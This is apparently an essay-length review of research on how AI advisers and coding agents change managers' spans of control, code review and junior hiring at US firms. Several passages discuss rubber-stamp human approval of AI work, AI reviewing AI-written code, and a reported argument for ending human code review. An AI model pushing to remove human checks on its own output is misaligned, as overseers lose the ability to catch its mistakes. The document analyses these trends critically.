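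She could look for other options herself, but that takes time, and managers in flatter firms have less time for each decision. A manager who sets aside two hours a day for approvals has six minutes for each of 20 proposals, or 36 seconds for each of 200. If people's judgement gets worse as they oversee more decisions, then beyond some number the machine is effectively in charge. Joshua Gans calls this "real machine authority" in his slides in the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In that case AI can widen spans of control well past the limit implied by the minimum time needed for coordination, but only because managers have stopped making some of the decisions they sign.

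The manager could also challenge the AI by telling it that the firm is short of cash, or that this customer matters more than usual, and see whether it changes its recommendation. Park tested how well this works by giving four models 20 business scenarios with two options each, then varying the circumstances to give the models legitimate reasons to switch. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one before and one after alignment, the training a vendor uses to steer a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Alignment made Llama substantially less able to change its recommendation. GPT and Claude were at least as rigid as the aligned Llama.

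In a second set of tasks, the models ranked the interests of groups affected by a decision. Alignment changed which groups the models put first but didn't make them neutral. A firm that uses such a model therefore takes on some of the vendor's priorities. It can change its prompts and working methods, but it has no access to the training. In Dessein's terms, the firm has an adviser whose aims may differ from its own, and it can't clearly see or correct the difference.

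Park also works out how far a model would have to move to reverse itself. If it recommends one option with probability p, its distance from an even split is

½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. It is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99%, and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. So a model that gives the same recommendation 99 times in 100 is about three times as far from changing its recommendation as one that gives it 90 times in 100. The formula doesn't show whether a good argument can move a model that far. That depends on how far the vendor's training allows the model to move, which Park can only infer from behavior for commercial models.

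Firms should sometimes want an AI assistant whose answers don't change easily. One that would help hide a safety defect once somebody told it that sales were down would be dangerous. But the same rigidity can mislead a manager who has to sign off on a decision. If she asks the same question in three ways and gets the same answer, she may count it as three confirmations. If the model would have given that answer almost regardless of what she told it, she has learned very little from asking again.

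She needs a source of judgement that doesn't come from the AI. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), Matthew Dixon, who is not the Dixon of the robot studies, has the firm keep a separate, tested way of reaching a recommendation and take a weighted average of that recommendation and the AI's. If the AI suggests a credit limit of $80,000, the bank's established method gives $50,000, and the AI's weight is 0.3, the limit is $59,000. The AI's weight rises as evidence of its reliability builds up and falls when the risk grows. The AI's stated confidence should have little influence on that weight.

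In simulations, this method did better than five simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly returned to the established method did better. Averaging suits quantities such as credit limits and budgets, but many management decisions, such as whether to dismiss someone, can't be averaged. For those, the weight can only determine who makes the final decision.

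Either way, somebody has to keep using the second method. In the example based on Athey and colleagues' model, the employee who had the final say stopped putting in effort once the AI's reach rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and approved whatever it suggested from then on. A firm could ask managers to write down their own choice before they see the AI's, which would at least show whether they had one. That takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and managers may no longer have that time if the firm has given them more people to supervise because of the saving.

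## Programmers given an AI assistant, then an AI agent

Firms rarely record how carefully a manager reads a proposal before she approves it, but software teams come close. A programmer usually submits work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the shared code. The system records who wrote the change, who commented on it and who approved it.

Programmers also got AI that advises, and a few years later AI that acts. The first version of GitHub Copilot was an assistant that suggested the next lines of code as someone typed. Since late 2024, many programmers have used agents instead. The programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the existing code, edits files and runs commands.

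### Copilot and open-source maintainers

GitHub is the main platform for open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. When it opened Copilot to the public in June 2022, most users had to pay $10 a month after a trial. GitHub gave free access to maintainers, the people who run a project, if their project ranked high enough on an internal list. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues used this rule as a natural experiment. Maintainers didn't know how the ranking worked or where the cut-off was, so chance largely determined whether someone near it qualified.

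The sample was 50,032 maintainers of popular projects who had not used Copilot's trial version. Without free access, about 44% of a maintainer's recorded actions were coding and about 40% were project management, which includes handling reported problems, planning and reviewing other people's changes. Free access raised the share of coding by 5.4 percentage points and lowered the share of project management by 10 points. The shift was strongest in the first year but lasted at least two years.

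Maintainers with free access also worked more on their own. They made more changes directly and submitted slightly fewer pull requests. They asked colleagues for fewer reviews, assigned fewer problems to others and reviewed fewer pull requests. The number of people they worked alongside fell by 17, from about 22. They also tried more projects and programming languages that were new to them.

Less established maintainers moved further from project management to coding than more established ones. Hoffmann and colleagues split the sample by followers, years on GitHub, achievements on the platform and how central they were to a project's code, and the lower half moved further on every measure. They call this half "lower ability", but everyone in it helped to run a popular project.

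These effects are too large for Copilot use alone to explain easily. Free access raised the share of maintainers who used Copilot at any point in the first year only from about 10% to 16%. Even if all of those users had started with the average share of project management and then given it up completely, the overall average would have fallen by about 6 points, but the study finds a fall of 10. If they had all worked alone, the average number of collaborators would have fallen by three or four instead of 17.

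Hoffmann and colleagues note that they probably undercount Copilot use, because their data leave out licences bought by companies. Maintainers who didn't use Copilot may also have changed how they worked because colleagues on the same project used it. Something other than Copilot may have differed at the cut-off, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had manipulated the ranking, and they also found a shift towards coding with two other statistical methods. The shift is therefore believable, but its size doesn't reliably show how much Copilot changes the work of each person who uses it.

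The data also cover only public projects. In 45.5% of cases, maintainers used Copilot in weeks when they had no public activity. If maintainers moved some joint work to private projects, the study would record less collaboration even though they worked with as many people as before.

### What the Copilot study implies for managers

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that generative AI could flatten hierarchies. In Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025), Hoffmann says people can now work things out "without the need for that extra layer of management." According to the article, firms will likely need fewer middle managers, and those who remain will likely do more hands-on work.

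But open-source maintainers, unlike salaried managers, don't set contributors' pay or appraise them, and contributors who disagree with a maintainer can copy the project and run their own version. The study has no data on reporting lines, layers or the number of managers. Maintainers who used a company email address showed similar shifts, which makes it more likely that employees respond in the same way, but the data still cover only their work on public projects.

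Maintainers resemble the expert in the two-layer firm, since they answer questions and check other people's work. However, the free access went to maintainers, not to the many outside contributors who bring them questions and changes, so the contributors still needed at least as much help as before. When a maintainer reviewed fewer of their changes, either someone else reviewed them or the contributors waited. A firm that removed a layer of managers because they were reviewing less work would still need someone to do the reviews.

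The fall in maintainers' own requests for help is better evidence for a flatter structure. If programmers ask colleagues for fewer reviews and pass on fewer problems, they use less of other people's time. In a firm, that could let one expert support more programmers.

Trials inside companies give more reliable evidence on output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer gave a random subset of developers an assistant that completes code. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. That fits the Copilot study's finding that the less established maintainers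 changed most.

### Cursor's agent

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, added an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied how this changed the work of Cursor's users. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes the study, which covers 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations.

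To estimate the effect on output, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that already used Cursor with eight that didn't. After the agent became the default, the number of changes merged each week rose by 39% relative to the comparison group. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise significantly over the next six months. With only 32 organisations in the comparison, a few unusual ones could have changed the 39% estimate a good deal.

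The findings on experience come from far more people. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience were 6% more likely to accept the agent's code, and differences in seniority and industry did not fully explain this. Less experienced workers, by contrast, accept more code from tools that complete it as they type. More experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote anything and less likely to ask it to explain code. People who planned first accepted more of the agent's work, which suggests that they gave it better instructions.

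A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of skill, however, unless someone also measures the quality of the accepted code. A developer may accept more code because she asked for the right thing or because she checks it less carefully. Designers, who usually know less about code than engineers, accepted the agent's code 14% more often. They may have given it easier tasks or missed errors that an engineer would have seen.

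Sarkar's study suggests that skill in specifying and judging work becomes more valuable when an agent writes the code. The two-layer model similarly predicts that automation makes a firm want juniors who know more. Anthropic's data on coding agents suggest that this knowledge need not be about programming. People in every major occupation completed coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Success rose with expertise in the subject of the work, although experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. Anthropic counted a session as a success if there was evidence such as a passed test, which would not reveal every flaw.

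### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents inside a firm. It follows 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Its developers first used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

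The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

It is less clear how much of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to coworkers in the same months. They estimated the gain at about 1.5 times the earlier output, at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could reflect better models or pressure from the target. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. When the researchers summarised the gain as a single step at adoption, their estimates ranged from 14% to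 42%, depending on the method.

Front-line engineers gained 27% by this measure, and the three more senior groups gained 38% to 42%, but the differences between these four groups were not statistically significant. Managers gained 86%, probably because AI let people who had written little code return to it. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' guess that managers would do more hands-on work. It doesn't mean each manager can lead a larger team, because coding takes time away from managing subordinates. The study tracked code and reviews, so it doesn't show whether teams grew or the company cut any layers of management.

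### Who reviews the work

The number of pull requests at this company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the changes were longer too. The company handled the extra work mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | End of the study |
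|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before the target, 11 had no human review. It later produced about 310 in the same time, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before, but their reviewing grew much more slowly than the amount of new code.

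The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers are unlikely to have found time to read twice as much code with the same care. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' accounts, also suggests that a heavier load makes reviewers read less closely, partly because it reduces their motivation.

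The available measures of quality did not get worse. Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, service breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), found a temporary gain in speed but a lasting increase in code complexity. A company could have the same problem for some time before its programmers began reversing more changes.

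Reviewing is also different from approving. GitHub's own agent can write a change, test it and submit a draft, but it can't merge its own pull request, as AI Engineer describes, so a person still decides whether to accept the change. But the company that He and colleagues studied began, late in the study, to let AI approve some changes automatically.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that other companies should go further. Human review is meant to find defects, enforce a consistent style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of how the code is changing. The paper argues that agents can now do all four at lower cost. It also argues that the common compromise, in which agents write the code and people must review all of it, is unstable because review becomes the bottleneck and hurried approvals give a false sense of safety.

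The argument about false safety is strong, given how many silent approvals He and colleagues found. The case for replacing people altogether is weaker, because an AI reviewer can miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, as happened with the two agents in Anthropic's shop. An agent can also summarise a change for the team, but someone who reads only summaries gets less practice at judging code. A company that gives up human review would still need people with that skill when an agent makes a serious mistake.

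A more moderate policy would keep human review for risky changes and let AI approve the rest. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review and keep track of the code that nobody reads. Companies would then assign decision rights deliberately instead of losing control informally.

Developers also use AI to keep up with code they didn't write. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports on a later study of 500 companies by Cursor and Sarkar, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Requests for help with code review rose by 51% and with the overall design of software by 52%, compared with 15% for the appearance of screens. But the average user's total messages rose by 44%, so requests about review grew only slightly faster than overall use.

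### How many agents one person oversees

There is little good data on how many agents a programmer oversees. Cursor describes developers running several at once, and 35% of the company's own pull requests come from agents that work by themselves on remote computers, according to daily.dev. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, found that developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

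The number of agents may not be the best measure of span, because an agent can run for a minute or a day. The number of finished changes a person is responsible for is easier to compare. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer went from about 1.5 pull requests per working day to nearly three. Agents made this increase possible, but a developer can still read everything she submits at that rate. Keeping up is harder for her colleagues, who have to read her agents' work as well as their own agents' work.

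### Assistant and agent compared

| | Assistant that completes code | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | The programmer, with suggestions | The agent, on the programmer's instructions |
| Who checks it first | The programmer, as she types | The programmer, once the agent has a result |
| Who checks it next | Usually a colleague | A colleague less often, and another AI more often |
| Who approves it | A person | Usually a person, sometimes software |
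| Whose skill gains value | Less experienced programmers gain most | People who can specify and judge work, but output gains are similar across ranks |

Some of the contrast comes from the tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares three generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Code completion raised the number of changes developers recorded by 40%. Adding an agent that works alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding one that works independently brought it to 180%. Differences between samples can't easily explain the larger gains, because all three figures come from the same group of developers and the same measure of output. But the later tools also ran on better models, so the figures don't separate the effect of letting AI act from the effect of more capable AI.

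The same study finds that the 180% gain in changes to code shrinks to 50% for projects. MIT Sloan attributes the smaller gains at later stages to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. As agents write more code, a firm's output depends more on how quickly people can do this work.

The contrast over skill is less certain because the studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues found that an assistant increased the number of completed tasks more for less experienced developers. Sarkar found that experienced developers accepted more of an agent's code, which doesn't necessarily mean they gained more output. When He and colleagues measured output in a company that used agents, they found no clear difference between ranks. The evidence therefore suggests that agents remove the advantage assistants gave less experienced programmers, but it doesn't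 show that they reverse it.

The studies also disagree about review work, probably mainly because of who had the tool. In the Copilot study, few maintainers used Copilot, and the free access didn't affect most of the people who sent them changes. Maintainers could also leave a stranger's contribution unread. At the company with the target, nearly everyone used AI, and employees' changes had to be merged to count. An assistant could have caused a milder version of the same problem. If a whole company completed 26% more tasks, as in Cui and colleagues' trials, its reviewers would have about 26% more to read unless the company found more reviewers.

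## Layers, managers and junior jobs in US firms that adopted AI

Researchers use résumés, payroll records and job advertisements from thousands of firms to study whether companies have removed a layer of managers or hired fewer graduates, which records of code changes don't show. Before ChatGPT, US firms that invested in AI tended to end up with fewer layers and a larger share of junior staff. Since then, several studies have linked generative AI to fewer junior jobs, but another large study has linked it to more.

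### Counting layers in public companies

Ewens and Giroud infer layers from job moves in LinkedIn profiles. The average firm in their data has more than 1,000 job titles, so they first merge titles that share common words, which leaves about 260 roles per firm. A program then tries many rankings of these roles and keeps the ones in which the most moves go upwards. Several rankings usually tie, and the program tends to put roles in the same layer if their order often differs between the tied rankings.

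In the October 2025 version of the paper, this method gives an average of 9.5 layers across 3,128 public companies. A new recruit may have fewer than eight or nine bosses above her, though. Ewens and Giroud checked the method on the investment bank Jefferies, where bankers rise from analyst to associate, director and president. It ranked the four jobs correctly, with most analysts in layer 1, most associates in layer 8, directors in layer 9 and presidents in layer 10. But the layers between analysts and associates mostly held people in other kinds of work. When the researchers included only the bankers, presidents were in layer 6.

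To measure AI use, they take the share of each firm's job advertisements that are for AI work. This share changes from year to year, so no firm has a single adoption date. They then compare each firm with itself in other years, allowing for its size and for trends common to all firms. If the AI share of advertisements rises by five percentage points, the estimate implies about 3% fewer layers, or a third of a layer in a typical firm with 11. The plausible range runs from about 6% fewer to no change. (For comparison, pharmaceutical companies added about 3% to their layers when the pandemic raised demand for vaccines.)

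Ewens and Giroud got similar results with three other measures of AI hiring, and when they looked only at each firm's total change over the available years. But all four measures come from the same job advertisements, so they aren't independent tests.

A bigger problem is that firms rarely change their number of layers. Only 18% of the companies did so between 2016 and 2023, and a change occurred in 3.9% of the yearly observations. At that rate, the 5,505 observations in the AI analysis would include about 215 changes. Three-quarters of all changes were increases, so only about 50 would be reductions. The result may therefore mean that firms hiring for AI added layers more slowly than other firms, not that they removed any.

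The average number of layers across all public companies fell during these years. Most companies that changed their number of layers added one, so the fall probably came mainly from companies going public or ceasing to be public.

Very little of this can be due to generative AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so only the last of the eight years came after it. For many firms, the AI analysis may not include even that year, because it averages fewer than four years of data per firm, compared with seven in the full sample. In the late 2010s, firms advertising for AI work usually wanted someone to build prediction software, not to introduce a chatbot or an agent.

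Ewens and Giroud's revised paper covers 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees and reports an average of six layers instead of ten. Most of the difference must come from the researchers' choices about data and method, because firms can't have lost 40% of their layers between two drafts. The revised abstract still reports that firms flatten after adopting AI, and a new way of counting may change a percentage effect less than it changes the count. The abstract no longer mentions that firms with more layers have more educated staff, which was the paper's main support for the knowledge account of hierarchies, though the researchers may have cut this for space.

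### More junior staff, before generative AI

An older study, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022), looked at the mix of ranks instead of the number of layers. It used résumés to track public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, and measured AI investment by the growth in the share of employees with AI skills. Where this growth was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between firms, the share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percentage points. The share of middle managers fell by 0.8 points and the share of senior managers by 0.7.

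A firm's mix of ranks in 2010 did not predict how much it later invested in AI, so the shift toward flatter hierarchies wasn't simply a result of flatter firms investing more. Babina and colleagues attribute the shift to better data processing, which makes knowledge easier to get, an explanation similar to the knowledge account.

But "junior" in this study means anyone in an entry-level job or a job without subordinates. A data scientist with a doctorate counts as junior if she manages no one, so some of the extra juniors may have been the AI specialists themselves. The new staff were also highly educated. The same difference in AI investment was associated with a 7.2 percentage point fall in the share of employees without a college education. Firms mostly used this AI to develop new products, which gave them a reason to hire.

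These findings are weak evidence about the effects of generative AI, which can write first drafts and routine code. Firms that adopted the earlier AI hired a new kind of junior employee, whereas generative AI can do much of the work that junior employees already did.

### Firms that recruited people to introduce generative AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had deliberately brought generative AI into their work. In the May 2026 version of the paper, they searched almost 200 million US job advertisements for words such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", and found at least one in about 603,000. They then used a language model to pick out the advertisements for people who would build the technology into the firm's own work, which left about 132,000. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one of these.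 By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but 16% of the jobs.

After ChatGPT came out, mentions of generative AI in employees' descriptions of their work increased much more at the adopting firms than elsewhere, which supports this measure. The measure misses firms whose staff use AI without any formal project, which probably makes the estimated effects too small.

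Junior jobs here are those in the two lowest of seven seniority levels. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so with no visible break.

Those six quarters are counted from early 2023, not from each firm's adoption date. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month placed their first advertisement of this kind, so by this measure fewer than 500 of the 10,433 adopters could have adopted AI by the time the decline began.

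Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do. A company that expects AI to do a job in two years may decide not to train someone for it now. They point out that the fall in junior jobs could be temporary if firms overestimated what AI would soon do.

They also repeated the analysis using each firm's own adoption date. There was no significant difference in junior employment in the eight quarters before the first advertisement, but it began to fall about two quarters afterward and was 8% lower after eight. This is better evidence that adoption matters, but it fits poorly with the idea that firms in general cut back before adopting. If firms that adopted in 2024 had been hiring fewer juniors since early 2023, their junior employment should have fallen before they adopted. The early decline would therefore have to come mainly from the firms that adopted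 first.

Firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs by hiring fewer juniors. Departures of juniors also fell relative to other firms, but hiring fell much more. Promotions out of junior jobs rose very slightly.

To see how jobs changed, Hosseini and Lichtinger matched about 355,000 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of work tasks. At adopting firms, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior ones. The change in how often a task appeared was about 15 to 17 percentage points lower for the tasks most exposed to AI than for the least exposed, though these estimates are only marginally significant. They found no clear sign that tasks once typical of senior jobs were moving into junior ones.

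*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) examines job advertisements at three levels of seniority. It suggests that firms both shift their junior hiring between kinds of jobs and rewrite the jobs they continue to advertise, a change that a count of junior jobs alone would miss. Junior hiring grew in some parts of the market, where the jobs became less exposed to AI, and shrank in others, where they became more exposed.

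### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records instead of résumés. Its August 2026 revision follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. The researchers don't know which firms use AI. They compare occupations by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with, and use age in place of rank.

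Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. It grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed jobs, there were 89 at the end, when there would have been 110 if their employment had kept pace. That is a shortfall of 19%. On the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, so they aren't comparable.)

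Experienced workers in the same occupations show no such gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The gap among young workers comes from hiring, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. After 2022, young workers' likelihood of leaving their employers fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then separate occupations by how people use AI in them, using data Anthropic publishes on whether users hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with it. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The link weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people more often worked with the AI, employment of young workers did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

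This matches the two-layer model, in which a firm needs fewer juniors for the same output if AI does their work, but just as many if it only helps them. It is also some of the best evidence that AI plays a part, since there is no obvious reason why a general downturn in hiring would follow this division. But the users of one product may not represent everyone in an occupation. People also tend to hand simple, standard tasks to AI, so the measure may partly pick out occupations whose entry-level jobs were vulnerable for other reasons, such as outsourcing.

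The evidence on pay is less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), whose data cover 138 million US workers, find that starting pay for new junior positions fell 6.3% at firms with more exposed jobs, relative to less exposed firms, while senior pay held steady or rose. Both could be right if firms lowered their offers to new recruits without cutting existing salaries. Azar and colleagues also find that exposed firms reduced the share of junior employees and raised the share of mid-level ones.

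### Evidence of growth, and of no effect

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses companies' payments to identify which ones are paying for AI, something job advertisements and measures of an occupation's exposure to AI don't show. The researchers matched card transactions and bills processed by the finance platform Ramp to workforce records for 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They count a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI.

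The top third of adopters by AI spending per employee had 10.2% more staff over the two years after adoption than similar firms that adopted later. Their entry-level staff grew by 12.0%. The other two-thirds of adopters showed no detectable change. Even the top third spent modestly at first, an average of about $30 per employee per month, according to HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*.

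In this result, the hierarchy grew but its proportions hardly changed. If total staff grows by 10.2% and entry-level staff by 12.0%, the entry-level share rises by less than 2% of its previous level. A firm with 40 entry-level employees in every 100 would end up with nearly 41 in every 100.

Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that adopters were already larger, more technical and growing faster than other firms, so they compare adopters with firms that adopted later. That removes some of the bias. But a company may buy AI when it expects to expand, and the spending would then come before the growth without causing it.

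Rapid hiring can also push a firm into the high-intensity group, because intensity is measured as AI spending in the first three months divided by headcount just before adoption. Suppose two firms with 100 employees each spend $30 a month per person, and one hires 20 people in those months. Its monthly spending rises to $3,600, which counts as $36 per employee. Early hiring can't easily explain why the gap kept widening over two years, unless firms that were growing fast at adoption continued to do so.

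The growth was also concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies. The study's definition of AI spending includes the computing power and model access a company would buy to build AI products for sale. Some of the heaviest spenders may have grown because customers wanted their AI products, not because AI made their own staff more productive.

Kharazian and colleagues may disagree with Hosseini and Lichtinger because the two studies sample different kinds of firms or define adoption differently. Both studies use workforce records from Revelio Labs and count the same two levels as junior, so the staff data don't explain the disagreement. The choice of comparison group doesn't explain it either, because Kharazian and colleagues find even larger gains when they compare adopters with firms that never adopted. A company that recruits someone to rebuild its work around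 AI may well be planning to automate, while one that buys subscriptions and coding tools may mainly be equipping its staff. Neither study tests this, though it would fit the difference in the payroll data between tasks handed over to AI and tasks shared with it.

Several other studies find little or no effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of Danish workers to employment records and found no effect of generative AI on earnings or hours. Those outcomes could stay the same even if firms had begun to hire fewer beginners, because a person who is never hired has no earnings at the firm that could fall. In the United States, Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, and the Financial Times each found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the government's monthly household survey.

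Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this survey includes too few young people in exposed jobs to give precise estimates. They also concede that the divergence is stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Their main sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period, and it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The 19% figure therefore describes young people at these firms, and the national figure is probably smaller.

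Kharazian and colleagues criticize exposure scores more broadly. Two firms with identical staff get the same score even if only one uses AI, and different scores disagree about the same occupation. Their example is computer programmers, who rank in the 99th percentile on one index and the 88th on another. But both ranks are in the most exposed fifth, so this disagreement would not affect the payroll comparison. The scores' failure to distinguish firms that use AI from those that do not is a more serious weakness.

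### Interest rates, over-hiring and job titles

US interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. Technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either change could have reduced hiring of young people in office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects.

The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. The two columns use different sets of firms.

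| What the comparison allows for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this at the firm level and found no evidence that junior employment responded differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy at adopters than at other firms.

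Over-hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the payroll data, employment in exposed occupations had already risen and fallen relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. By November 2022 it was back to roughly its pre-pandemic relative level, and it then fell further. A correction after a hiring boom would explain the return to the old level, but not the continued decline below it. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

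Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, find that advertisements for junior jobs in occupations exposed to generative AI fell considerably more than those for senior jobs. But the gap opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and nothing changed when ChatGPT came out. Differences in how suitable occupations were for remote work explained the part of the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT.

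This directly challenges Hosseini and Lichtinger's interpretation. It is a weaker challenge to the payroll results, where allowing for remote work removes only a small part of the gap. Advertisements also don't always match employment, because firms may advertise jobs they never fill, or stop advertising well before their staff numbers fall. Still, if AI were the main cause, one would expect some change in the advertisements after it became available.

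Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, removing half or more of the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be particularly good at what people learn from textbooks and courses, in which case the education adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second explanation. If the part removed by the education adjustment had nothing to do with AI, exposure to AI would account for at most a quarter to a half of the original gap in these figures.

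A general slowdown in hiring could also produce much of the pattern without AI. Employees aged 22 to 25 all age out of that group within four years, so a firm has to keep hiring young people to maintain their number. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, and more of their workers start at 22 or later. Less exposed jobs may already have many workers who started at 18 and can age into the group. If every firm hired less, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds would probably fall faster in exposed jobs.

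Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same divergence appears among 18- to 21-year-olds, though that sample is smaller and more volatile. They also find that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs so much that it no longer replaced those who left the group, which did not happen for other workers. This makes a uniform slowdown less likely, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference.

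Job titles can also mislead when companies change them. If a company renames its junior analysts "analysts", a database built on titles may move them up a level, making it look as if the company cut junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked for this using the wording of job titles and employees' years of experience. Any shift at adopting firms was too small to explain their result. Their measure of seniority also depends partly on age and previous jobs. The payroll study offers an independent check because it uses workers' ages, which don't change when their jobs are renamed.

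Inflated titles could also affect layer counts. A company that calls a shop worker an "assistant manager" may seem to have an extra rank. Ewens and Giroud argue that their method mostly avoids this, because a title forms its own layer only if many people move up from it, which rarely happens with an inflated title.

The decline in hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI therefore seems real, at least in the firms these data cover. The main evidence that AI caused some of the decline is the difference between tasks handed over to AI and tasks shared with it, along with the timing of adoption within firms. The share due to AI remains very uncertain, and none of these studies can rule out that it is small.

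### Why fewer juniors means a narrower span

Hiring fewer juniors changes the measured span of control even if the firm keeps every manager and layer. For example, a firm with 100 juniors, 20 supervisors and one head might adopt AI and stop replacing some of the juniors who leave, until it has 9% fewer juniors, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimate. The table counts only people.

| | Juniors | Supervisors | Juniors per supervisor | Levels of management |
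|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Nine fewer juniors | 91 | 20 | 4.6 | 2 |
| The same, with two supervisors fewer | 91 | 18 | 5.1 | 2 |
| The same, with four supervisors fewer | 91 | 16 | 5.7 | 2 |

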